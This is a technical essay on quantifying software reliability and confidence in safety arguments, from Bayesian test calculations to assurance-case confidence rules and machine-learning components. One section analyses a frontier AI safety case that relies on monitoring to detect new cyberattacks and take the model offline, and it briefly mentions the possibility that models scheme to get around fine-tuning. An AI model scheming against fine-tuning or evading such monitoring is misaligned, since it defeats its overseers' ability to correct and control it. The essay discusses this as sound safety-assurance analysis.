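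In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined possible ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They first calculated how long a direct test would take. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

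One possible shortcut is to correct each error as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli took published failure data for six programs and fitted a curve to each. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the curve, the developer would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining errors cause failures so rarely. The estimates for the other programs range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

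Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, the rate at which two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and the target is achievable. But if programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, the true rate of joint failure might be 10⁻⁷ per hour. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure in either case. To know that joint failures are rare enough, the developer has to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same target. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

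These results do not apply to the chemical plant, because its shutdown system faces few demands and a simulator can produce them quickly. Butler and Finelli accept this in principle. They calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough to support even a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. They add that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that someone still has to check the answers. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing cannot be sped up much.

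Designers can avoid needing such figures. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Plants that need more protection must get it from a separate system. Littlewood and Strigini think the good development practice that aviation relies on falls far short of showing that software meets a requirement of 10⁻⁹.

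### Conservative Bayesian inference

For more modest targets, prior belief can replace some of the tests, but it is hard to specify. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible range of the pfd, far more than an assessor can usually justify. A common choice is to treat all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this uniform prior, the probability that the pfd is at most b after n tests without failure is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹, almost exactly the classical confidence. But the uniform prior also implies a 50% chance that the untested system fails on more than half of all demands, which no sensible assessor believes.

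Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only the prior beliefs that the assessor is prepared to state. Bishop and colleagues introduced it in the 2011 paper that extended the worst-case formula for doubt. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the shutdown system's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, perhaps after a careful analysis of a short program, and states nothing else. Many prior distributions fit this statement, and CBI finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the limit of 5×10⁻⁴ after the tests.

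The 90% could lie anywhere between 0 and 10⁻⁴. Tests without failures most strongly support a pfd of zero, so the pessimist puts all of it at 10⁻⁴. The other 10% could lie anywhere above 10⁻⁴. A system that fails one time in ten would soon fail a test, so the pessimist puts this part just above 5×10⁻⁴, where a system over the limit is most likely to pass. Salako and Zhao (2022) review the theorem behind this worst case in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

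After n clean tests, the confidence that the pfd is within the limit is

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.9995ⁿ).

For 99% confidence, the first term in the bracket has to be 99 times the second. Before the tests it is nine times as large, so the tests have to multiply the ratio by 11:

(0.9999 ÷ 0.9995)ⁿ = 11

n = ln 11 ÷ ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.9995) = 2.398 ÷ 0.0004001 ≈ 5,993.

About 6,000 tests are therefore enough, compared with 9,209 under the classical rule. If the assessor is only 50% sure at the start, the two terms start equal and the tests must multiply their ratio by 99, which takes about 11,500 tests. The classical rule needs fewer because its 99% is not a probability that the claim is true. The uniform prior gives a similar result to the classical rule for a different reason. It puts most of the doubt on very unreliable systems, which tests soon rule out, whereas CBI puts all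 the doubt on a system that barely misses the limit. In this example, CBI needs fewer tests than the classical rule only if the assessor starts more than about 71% sure.

The starting belief also has to be about a stricter figure than the limit. If the limit is 5×10⁻⁴, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system meets 4×10⁻⁴ needs about 24,000 tests. An assessor who starts out 90% sure only that it meets 5×10⁻⁴ stays at 90% however many tests it passes, because in the worst case the system is either at the limit or just above it, and tests can't distinguish the two.

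Even with CBI, the fleet has too few operating hours to support the aviation target. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and wants 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁹. By the same calculation, the assessor would need 2.7 billion failure-free hours. The fleet's 90 million hours would raise the confidence only from 90% to 90.7%.

### Several beliefs, and the chance that the system works next time

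An operator may care less about the limit than about whether the system will work the next few times. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for this case. The assessor divides the range of possible pfds into any number of intervals and states a probability pᵢ for each. The tests then produce k successes and r failures. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst prior puts each pᵢ on a single value xᵢ in its interval, or at its edge. They then look for the values that minimise the probability of m further successes:

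Σ xᵢʳ(1 − xᵢ)ᵐ⁺ᵏpᵢ ÷ Σ xᵢʳ(1 − xᵢ)ᵏpᵢ.

When there have been no failures, the answer depends on one critical pfd, y\*. Intervals below y\* put their probability at their upper end, intervals above it at their lower end, and the interval that contains y\* puts its probability on y\* itself. If φ\* is the minimum, then

φ\* = (1 − y\*)ᵐ × (m + k) ÷ k.

The critical value, y\*, lies between the extremes. A very high pfd would make future failures likely, but the clean tests have made it implausible, while a very low one would add little to the probability of failure. For the assessor who was 90% sure that the pfd was no worse than 10⁻⁴, the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 10 before any tests. After 6,000 clean tests, it is about 1 in 9,400, and y\* is about 2.7×10⁻⁴.

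That value is well within the limit of 5×10⁻⁴, but the earlier calculation put the doubt just above it. The worst case therefore depends on the claim, as Bishop and colleagues warned.

If the assessor has stated only one belief, a single failure in 6,000 tests reduces the guaranteed probability that the system works next time to zero. The 90% might all have been on a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure has disproved. That leaves only the 10%, for which the assessor has not ruled out a pfd close to 1. To avoid this, the assessor has to state at least three intervals, including a separate one for pfds at or close to zero.

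Salako and Muhammad compare the worst case with the uniform prior for a program that should handle its next 46 demands with about 99% probability. The assessor in their example states only three probabilities, and all three agree with the uniform prior.

| Failures so far | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
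| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

With no failures, the smooth shape of the uniform prior alone reduces the number of demands needed by about 42,000, although the assessor has no evidence for that shape. The interval boundaries also matter. The top interval in the table begins at 10⁻⁴. If it began at 3×10⁻⁴, no amount of successful operation after a failure would be enough, because the guaranteed probability of handling 46 demands could never exceed 98.6%.

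The method still depends on the assessor's numbers, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that nobody has settled how best to derive them from evidence such as code analysis or a supplier's record. In the shutdown example, an assessor who enters 90% instead of 50% needs 5,500 fewer tests, so the reasons for the 90% deserve as much scrutiny as the tests.

### When more successful tests lower confidence

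All these calculations assume independent tests. Software can break that assumption in several ways. One failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause the next, or a plant may stay for some time in a condition that the program handles badly. Salako and Zhao wanted assessors to be able to doubt independence without having to reject it. They used a model from 1973 with two numbers, the pfd x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures and successes come in clusters. The probability of n successes in a row is

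(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When λ is at its maximum of 1, every test repeats the result of the first. The second factor is then 1, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests are run. A system with a pfd just above 5×10⁻⁴ would have a 99.95% chance of passing a million tests.

Now suppose the assessor who is 90% sure of 10⁻⁴ also sees a small chance that the tests are positively correlated. The pessimist assigns that chance to a system just above the limit with λ = 1. With a 1% doubt, the confidence in the limit after n clean tests becomes

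0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.09 × 0.9995ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9995).

| Clean tests | Certain of independence | 0.1% doubt | 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| 12,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 85.8% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

With a 1% doubt, the assessor's confidence peaks at just over 97% after about 7,200 tests, so it never reaches 99%. Every further success lowers it, because a longer clean record increasingly favours the bad system with perfectly correlated tests. That system is almost certain to pass 50,000 tests, while a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has only a 0.7% chance of passing 50,000 independent tests.

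When a system passes far more tests than even a good system should, the assessor has reason to suspect the tests. If the test generator never produces a fast rise in pressure, a controller that misses fast rises will keep passing no matter how many tests are run. A faulty method for detecting failures has the same effect.

Doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the limit that a test series supports. In an example from Salako and Zhao's second paper, 100,000 tests without a failure support a pfd limit of 4.7×10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence if the tests are certainly independent. A doubt of 0.35% raises that limit to 0.1. By contrast, doubt about negative correlation, where a success tends to follow a failure, makes almost no difference as long as no test has failed.

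The decline depends on the assumption that even a good system sometimes fails. If the assessor is 90% sure that the program has no faults at all, a long clean record no longer lowers confidence. With a 1% doubt about correlation, confidence rises to 98.9% and stays there. By then, almost certainly, either the program is perfect or the tests are useless, and more of the same tests can't show which. The belief in perfection hardly changed the worst case before testing, but it matters a great deal here.

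An early failure can also help build confidence. Under perfect correlation, a system that failed once would keep failing, so a failure followed by a long run of successes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then climb towards certainty if the assessor has stated a lower bound on the failure probability, though this takes many more successes than the classical rule suggests. But if the assessor's prior belief in positive correlation was at least as strong as the belief in the system, isolated failures reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero.

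The model is deliberately simple, keeping the correlation fixed throughout the tests and assuming that each result depends only on the one before. Few real test series are perfectly correlated, and an assessor who could justify an upper limit on λ would get a less pessimistic answer. Even so, the table shows that it makes sense to resolve the doubt about the tests before running another 50,000. The developer can compare the test demands with pressure records from the plant, and can check the judge of failure by error seeding, which the IEC lists in Part 7. In error seeding, someone plants errors in the program. If the developer makes the controller ignore fast rises and it still passes every test, the tests are faulty.

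## How to judge confidence in the whole argument

Error seeding can show how well the tests of the shutdown controller find errors, but the tests are only one part of the argument for the shutdown system. The assessor also has to believe, for example, that the sensor is accurate, that the plant installed the tested version, and that the hazard analysis lists the right emergencies. Suppose there are ten such claims and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence that all ten are true is only about 60%. It could be as high as 95% if the claims can only be false together, or as low as 50% if no two can be false at once. Even certainty about all ten would not justify the conclusion if the argument left out something it needed, such as a claim about the power supply.

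### How Assurance 2.0 examines an argument

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 framework, assessors first check the logic and the evidence, then look for objections, and then decide whether they can accept the doubts that remain. Calculating a probability is an optional last step.

Each claim should follow deductively from the subclaims beneath it. For example, the claim that a valve closes above 20 bar might rest on the subclaims that the sensor reads correctly, the controller orders closure above 20 bar, and the valve obeys the controller. The valve could still stay open if the power failed, so the developer adds a side-claim that nothing else can prevent closure. The side-claim makes the step valid and gives critics a specific statement to challenge.

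Deduction can't turn test results into certainty, so at the bottom of the argument the assessors judge whether the evidence is weighty enough to treat a claim as true. High confidence alone doesn't show this. An assessor who was 94% sure before the tests and 95% sure afterwards has learned little from them. Barrett and colleagues therefore compare P(C | E), the probability of a claim given the evidence, with P(C), its probability beforehand. When a second piece of evidence E₂ arrives after E₁, it multiplies the probability of the claim by

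P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁).

The ratio is large when E₂ would be surprising after E₁ unless the claim were true. After 9,000 successful tests with slow rises in pressure, another 1,000 like them would not be surprising, but a successful first test with fast rises might be. The framework has no threshold for how much weight is enough.

The assessors then look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim or a step in its argument if upheld. A defeater can concern the claim itself, such as a record of a valve that stayed open. It can concern the evidence, such as a badly calibrated test gauge. It can also concern the inference, even when the evidence is accepted, because tests with only slow rises don't support a claim about all emergencies. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim in doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it.

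Developers are poorly placed to find these doubts because they want the argument to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend having critics look for them, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. To save time, they suggest starting with the doubts most likely to be right and quickest to investigate.

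Some doubts will remain, and the developer has to show that the risk from them is negligible or manageable. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of static analysis warnings that people have to review by hand. Ten might be acceptable, but not 100. This step is harder for frontier AI. If a company's monitoring might miss a new type of cyberattack, for example, someone has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has yet imagined.

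### The product rule and the sum of doubts

If the assessors want a probability for the top claim, they need a rule for combining the probabilities below it. Suppose a claim C follows from subclaims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W. The argument supports C only if all of them are true, so

P(C) = P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

This is slightly pessimistic, because C could be true for some other reason. If the claims on the right are independent, the assessors can multiply their probabilities:

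P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ).

The sum of doubts avoids the assumption of independence. The argument fails if at least one of its claims is false, and the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

1 − P(C) ≤ [1 − P(W)] + [1 − P(S₁)] + … + [1 − P(Sₙ)].

The doubt about C is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims that support it. It equals the sum only when no two of the claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that it equals the sum if the doubts are independent, which isn't quite right, because two independent doubts of 10% give a combined doubt of 19%, not 20%.

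### Seven components of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on part of a safety case for a frontier AI model. The case is an "inability" argument that the model isn't capable of causing harm by helping with cyberattacks. Testers can check whether the model helps with known kinds of attack, but not with kinds that don't exist yet. The developer therefore also claims that it would detect any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

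Three subclaims support this, each with its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence is relevant. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Subclaim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
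| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The seventh component is a side-claim that the three stages follow each other without delay. Multiplying the three products gives 22%, and including this side-claim reduces the result to about 20%. The doubts in the table's six figures already add up to 130%, so the lower bound under the sum of doubts is zero.

To reach 95% for this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component:

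product rule: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927

sum of doubts: 7(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.9929.

The two rules nearly agree here because the doubts are small. But it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would withdraw a profitable model within a day. A complete safety case would also be much larger. If it had 130 components, 99.3% confidence in each would give only 40% overall by the product rule, and reaching 95% overall would require 99.96% confidence in each.

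Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If a developer splits a vague claim into five precise ones, this adds five visible doubts, and the calculated confidence may fall even though the argument has improved. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

### A panel of language models

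Some of these probabilities are forecasts about what people will do. Forecasters sometimes use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned the instances roles such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds, ending early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

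The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters. The team then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme to get around fine-tuning. When the team repeated the exercise ten times, the estimates varied by only four to seven percentage points.

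Consistent answers, which Barrett and colleagues value, can still be wrong. Fifty instances of one model have the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The Metaculus questions had definite answers, but "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" has no date or test for scoring the panel's 71%. The panel differed most from the human forecasters on political and organisational questions that depended on strategic decisions and recent events. Whether a company withdraws its model is such a question. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining language models with human forecasters.

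### Choosing a rule that fits the argument

In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts as general rules. They had found that both methods give very low confidence in an argument's top claim and depend little on the argument's structure. They now choose the calculation according to why a claim has several subclaims. In their example, three subclaims have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

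| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each depends on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
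| All remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | One minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Calculating the 76% requires additional estimates of how likely each later subclaim is if the earlier ones are true. The results range from 55% to 99.7%, so the choice of rule can change the answer far more than a few points of confidence in any subclaim.

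The AI example is a chain, because the developer can update the safety case only after detecting an attack and withdraws the model only after that update. Each subclaim assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product for the three subclaims, 22%, to be exact. The result is low because of the inputs, not because multiplication is unsuitable.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the average for arguments that take hazards one at a time, weighting each hazard by its share of the risk. This suits a claim about the next emergency at the chemical plant, which will involve either a slow or a fast rise in pressure. It overstates confidence in the claim that the developer has eliminated every hazard. With ten independent hazards and 90% confidence that each is gone, the average is 90%, but the probability that all ten are gone is 35%.

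### Arguments with two independent legs

A developer can also support the same claim with two different kinds of evidence, known as the legs of the argument. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, the chance that neither leg can be relied on is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005,

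so the two together give 99.5%. A second leg can therefore add more confidence than a great deal of extra work on the first.

This calculation can count the same belief twice. If the assessor started at 50% and each figure is that belief updated on one kind of evidence alone, Bayes' theorem gives a combined 99.4%, assuming independent errors. But if the assessor started at 90%, the static analysis changed nothing and the correct answer is 95%. The assessor needs to know how much each leg changed the starting belief, which is why Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence separately.

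The two legs of the argument may also share a weakness, such as an error in the specification they both rely on. If there is a 2% chance that the specification gives the wrong pressure limit, the two legs together cannot give more than 98% confidence that the controller meets the plant's real needs.

Bloomfield and Rushby put such concerns in a side-claim that the two legs, testing and static analysis, are sufficiently diverse. With 90% confidence in this claim, they multiply it by the combined confidence from the legs and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. That figure is too low if the only worry is that the static analysis repeats what the tests showed, because the assessor still has 95% confidence from testing. The combined figure should then be about 99%.

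### What the other methods need as inputs

Bayesian networks are the usual choice when claims depend on each other in complicated ways. The analyst draws a diagram with arrows between related claims and states how likely each claim is for every combination of the claims that affect it. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for a software test. With their invented numbers, a program that passed was 99.5% likely to be correct, but an incorrect program had a 33% chance of passing. The high figure came mostly from the assumption that about 98.5% of such programs were correct before testing. The network also showed that requiring a specification that is easy to test would cut an incorrect program's chance of passing from 33% to 13%.

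Dempster-Shafer theory separates doubt from ignorance. An assessor can put 70% of their belief on a claim being true and 10% on it being false, and leave 20% uncommitted. A Bayesian probability has to divide that 20% between true and false. Dempster-Shafer theory has several rules for combining evidence from different sources, and they can give different answers.

Certus (Diemert and Weber, 2025) lets assessors use words to express how strongly they believe a claim. It suggests nine levels of belief, from "reject" to "certain", and treats them as fuzzy sets, so a belief can belong partly to one level and partly to the next. For each step of the argument, the assessor writes a short expression that reviewers can read and disagree with. For example, an expression can give the parent claim the lowest level found among its subclaims.

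*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares what a user has to supply for one version of each method.

| Method | For each piece of evidence | For each step in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | A probability | Whether the subclaims are all needed or are alternatives, a weight for each, and an allowance for anything they leave out |
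| Dempster-Shafer theory | How acceptable the claim is, and how sure the assessor is of that | How to combine the subclaims, two parameters for each, and two rules for their joint effect |
| Certus | A level of belief | An expression that combines the levels |

They then estimated how long this takes for an argument with about 350 nodes, close to the average of six published cases. They assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine claims. Software would supply sensible defaults for most of these decisions, leaving 20% of the steps to specify in full. The estimates were about 14 hours for the Bayesian network, 26 for Dempster-Shafer theory and 13 for Certus.

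Diemert and Weber chose the times by intuition and call the results rough illustrations. The ranking also depends heavily on the assumption that an assessor spends five minutes on each of the two judgements that Dempster-Shafer theory requires for each piece of evidence. If an assessor made both in the same five minutes, the total would fall to about 15 hours and the three methods would take nearly the same time. Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, also does well only because of the defaults. If the user had to specify every combination of levels by hand, Certus would need more than 10,000 decisions, compared with 971 for the Bayesian network.

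None of the three totals is large compared with the months a team can spend on a safety case, but five minutes is very little time to judge a test series with 9,209 demands.

### The case against calculated confidence

More time would not help if the methods for quantifying confidence give wrong answers. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA. They slightly changed the inventors' own examples to look for absurd results, and found them for nine of the 12. They published a shorter version as a journal article in 2017.

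One method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, scored an argument that a system had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with strong evidence against it. The support for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument, because the evidence about the other 20 hazards outweighed the bad evidence about this one. When they then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

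Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe. Reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1% lowered that figure only to 86.4%. A third method rated a list of hazards on criteria such as whether different people had compiled and checked it, so two engineers known to be incompetent could earn a very high rating if their paperwork was in order.

Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that users have to enter, and few inventors explained what to do with the result. A regulator who receives a figure of 80% doesn't know whether that is enough to approve the system. Most of the inventors offered only a worked example. One pair had run an experiment with 31 master's students. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements differed when they repeated an assessment.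 That is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students to calibrate the method.

Graydon and Holloway want evidence that different assessors get similar results from the same argument, that unimportant changes in wording don't affect the results, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They note that repeatability alone proves little, because a method that always produces a rating of medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. They don't claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

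Practitioners are sceptical of quantitative methods too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and 13 had a negative view of these methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Several doubted that a single number could capture a detailed judgement about evidence. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

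### How the defenders reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that most of the absurd results come from applying numbers to arguments that are already broken. Under Assurance 2.0, strong evidence against one hazard claim would stop the assessment before anyone calculated confidence. Their method also multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim, so if the hazard list has only a 0.1% chance of being complete, the confidence in safety drops from 90% to 0.09%.

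Their answer about dividing hazards is weaker. They accept that two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and that splitting the first into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That is true of tests, but an analyst can split a hazard into ten variants without weakening the evidence for any of them. A better remedy is to give the ten parts together the same weight as the original, which keeps the average at 72.5% but requires the analyst to defend the weights.

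*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* addresses other complaints. The method in that 2026 paper uses subjective logic, which, like Dempster-Shafer theory, leaves room for ignorance. From r favourable and s unfavourable observations, it assigns

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

Eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give 80% belief and 20% uncertainty. For each step, the assessor has to state how well the conclusion follows if the premise is true, and how believable the conclusion would be if the premise were false. The method treats an assumption as a condition on the claim and uses it only once, so that the same doubt isn't counted again higher in the argument. It also distinguishes two reports about one claim from two claims that must both be true, and combines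 independent reports differently from dependent ones. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to systems already in operation, where new data can change the confidence.

These replies make the calculations more sensible, but they don't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The papers still rely on worked examples with assumed numbers, and nobody has shown that systems with higher scores fail less often. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and finding weaknesses. That use is reasonable because an assessor can learn which doubt matters most even if every input is off by a few points, but the numbers give a regulator no basis for approving one system at 95% and rejecting another at 94%.

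### Judging confidence without a number

Assessors who distrust the calculations can still examine confidence systematically. One way is to mark assurance claim points, the places in the argument where a reader might ask why a step deserves trust. The developer attaches a separate confidence argument to each. In the shutdown case, the main argument would include the claim that 9,209 clean tests support the limit on the probability of failure on demand. The confidence argument for that step would contain the reasons for thinking that the tests were realistic and that the testers recognised every failure. The main argument stays short, and a reviewer can find the supporting reasons quickly.

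Eliminative argumentation starts from the doubts instead. The developer lists the ways in which a claim could be false, the evidence could be bad or an inference could fail, and then tries to rule each one out. The missing fast rises are more likely to come up this way, because someone has to ask how the system could pass every test and still be dangerous. A developer who only writes reasons for trust can produce a long and convincing document without asking this. But the list includes only the doubts its writers think of, and the count of resolved doubts described earlier, such as 7|10, leaves out the rest. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether ruling out a doubt should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

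Confidence stated in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that left out engineers' serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold. An assessor who reports 95% confidence in the shutdown system should therefore also tell the plant's owner what the remaining 5% consists of, such as a possible error in the specification or an untested type of emergency.

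## How levels and numerical claims apply to machine-learning components

An assessor who doubts the shutdown controller can at least read its specification and its program. The assessor can do much less of this with machine learning, because the program's behaviour comes from examples. Suppose a railway wants a driverless train to brake for people on the track. Its engineers collect pictures from the driver's cab, label the ones that show a person, and train a neural network, which is a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer changes the weights until the network's answers match most of the labels, without anyone writing a rule for recognising a person.

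The example is hypothetical for now. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written for the train manufacturer Alstom, says that railways use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. Carmakers have gone further, and most of the standards and methods below come from their work.

### What changes when behaviour is learned

The specification of the shutdown system covers every pressure, because the valve must close above 20 bar and otherwise stay open. Nobody can define a person in pixels this completely, because people crouch, carry umbrellas and wear costumes. The labelled pictures are used instead of a definition, and they can't include every case.

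The network's errors are systematic, because once its weights are fixed after training, it normally gives the same answer to the same picture. If it misses a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark wall, it will miss her whenever that picture recurs. But the pictures vary so much, and the causes are so hard to trace, that the errors look random. A developer sees only that the network got 1% of the test pictures wrong. As with the controller that missed fast rises in pressure, the error rate depends on how often the difficult cases occur.

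A rigorous process does not remove these errors. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". The developers could complete every SIL 4 task for the training software and then train the network on pictures in which nobody is lying down. Code coverage would not reveal the gap, because one picture of an empty track runs nearly every statement in the network's program. Khlaaf adds that static analysis and formal verification don't carry over to learned models either. The usual tasks are still worth doing for the software around the model. In one case Khlaaf cites, an invalid number in the code of an AI system caused uncontrolled acceleration.

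*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (Institution of Engineering and Technology, 2024) describes a gap between the methods AI developers use and those safety standards recommend. Developers will have to close this gap with different safety arguments.

Engineers can narrow the problem by stating the conditions in which the network may work, called its operational design domain. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of a weld-inspection network that may receive only pictures within a set range of brightness, rotated by at most 30 degrees, with the part shifted by at most 5 millimetres. A simple program can check these limits, but a picture can satisfy them all and still show a weld unlike any in the training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that with deep neural networks nobody can be certain of good performance inside the limits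 or of poor performance outside them.

### From missed frames to hazards per hour

Suppose the train's network examines ten frames a second and misses a person in 1% of the frames that contain one. With a person always in view, it would miss them in 360 frames an hour. In railways, SIL 4 requires a hazard rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function, or less than one hazard in 11,000 years.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues set such hazard rates beside the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and conclude that the models fall short. They are probably right, but the two figures have different units. Accuracy is a share of pictures, whereas a hazard rate counts dangerous events over time. To get from one to the other, engineers need to know how often the train meets a person, how likely the network is to miss that person until it is too late to brake, and what else could prevent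 the hazard:

hazards per hour = encounters per hour × chance of missing the whole encounter × chance that nothing else helps.

Suppose the train meets a person on the track once in 1,000 hours. The person comes into view five seconds before it is too late for braking to help, so the network has 50 frames. A single detection starts the brakes, and there is no other protection. If the misses were independent, the chance of 50 in a row would be 0.01⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the train would fail to brake in time at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰³ per hour.

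A detector's errors in successive frames are not independent, because the next frame shows nearly the same scene a tenth of a second later. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. When the car turned into a low sun, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the network missed a pedestrian in 12 frames in a row. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds.

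Salako and Zhao's model of correlated tests gives a rough idea of the effect. If λ is the chance that a miss follows a miss, the chance of 50 misses in a row is 0.01 × λ⁴⁹.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing the whole encounter | Hazards per hour | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰³ | Far below the SIL 4 limit |
| 50% | 1.8×10⁻¹⁷ | 1.8×10⁻²⁰ | Far below the SIL 4 limit |
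| 90% | 5.7×10⁻⁵ | 5.7×10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 99% | 6.1×10⁻³ | 6.1×10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 100% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | Just misses SIL 1 |

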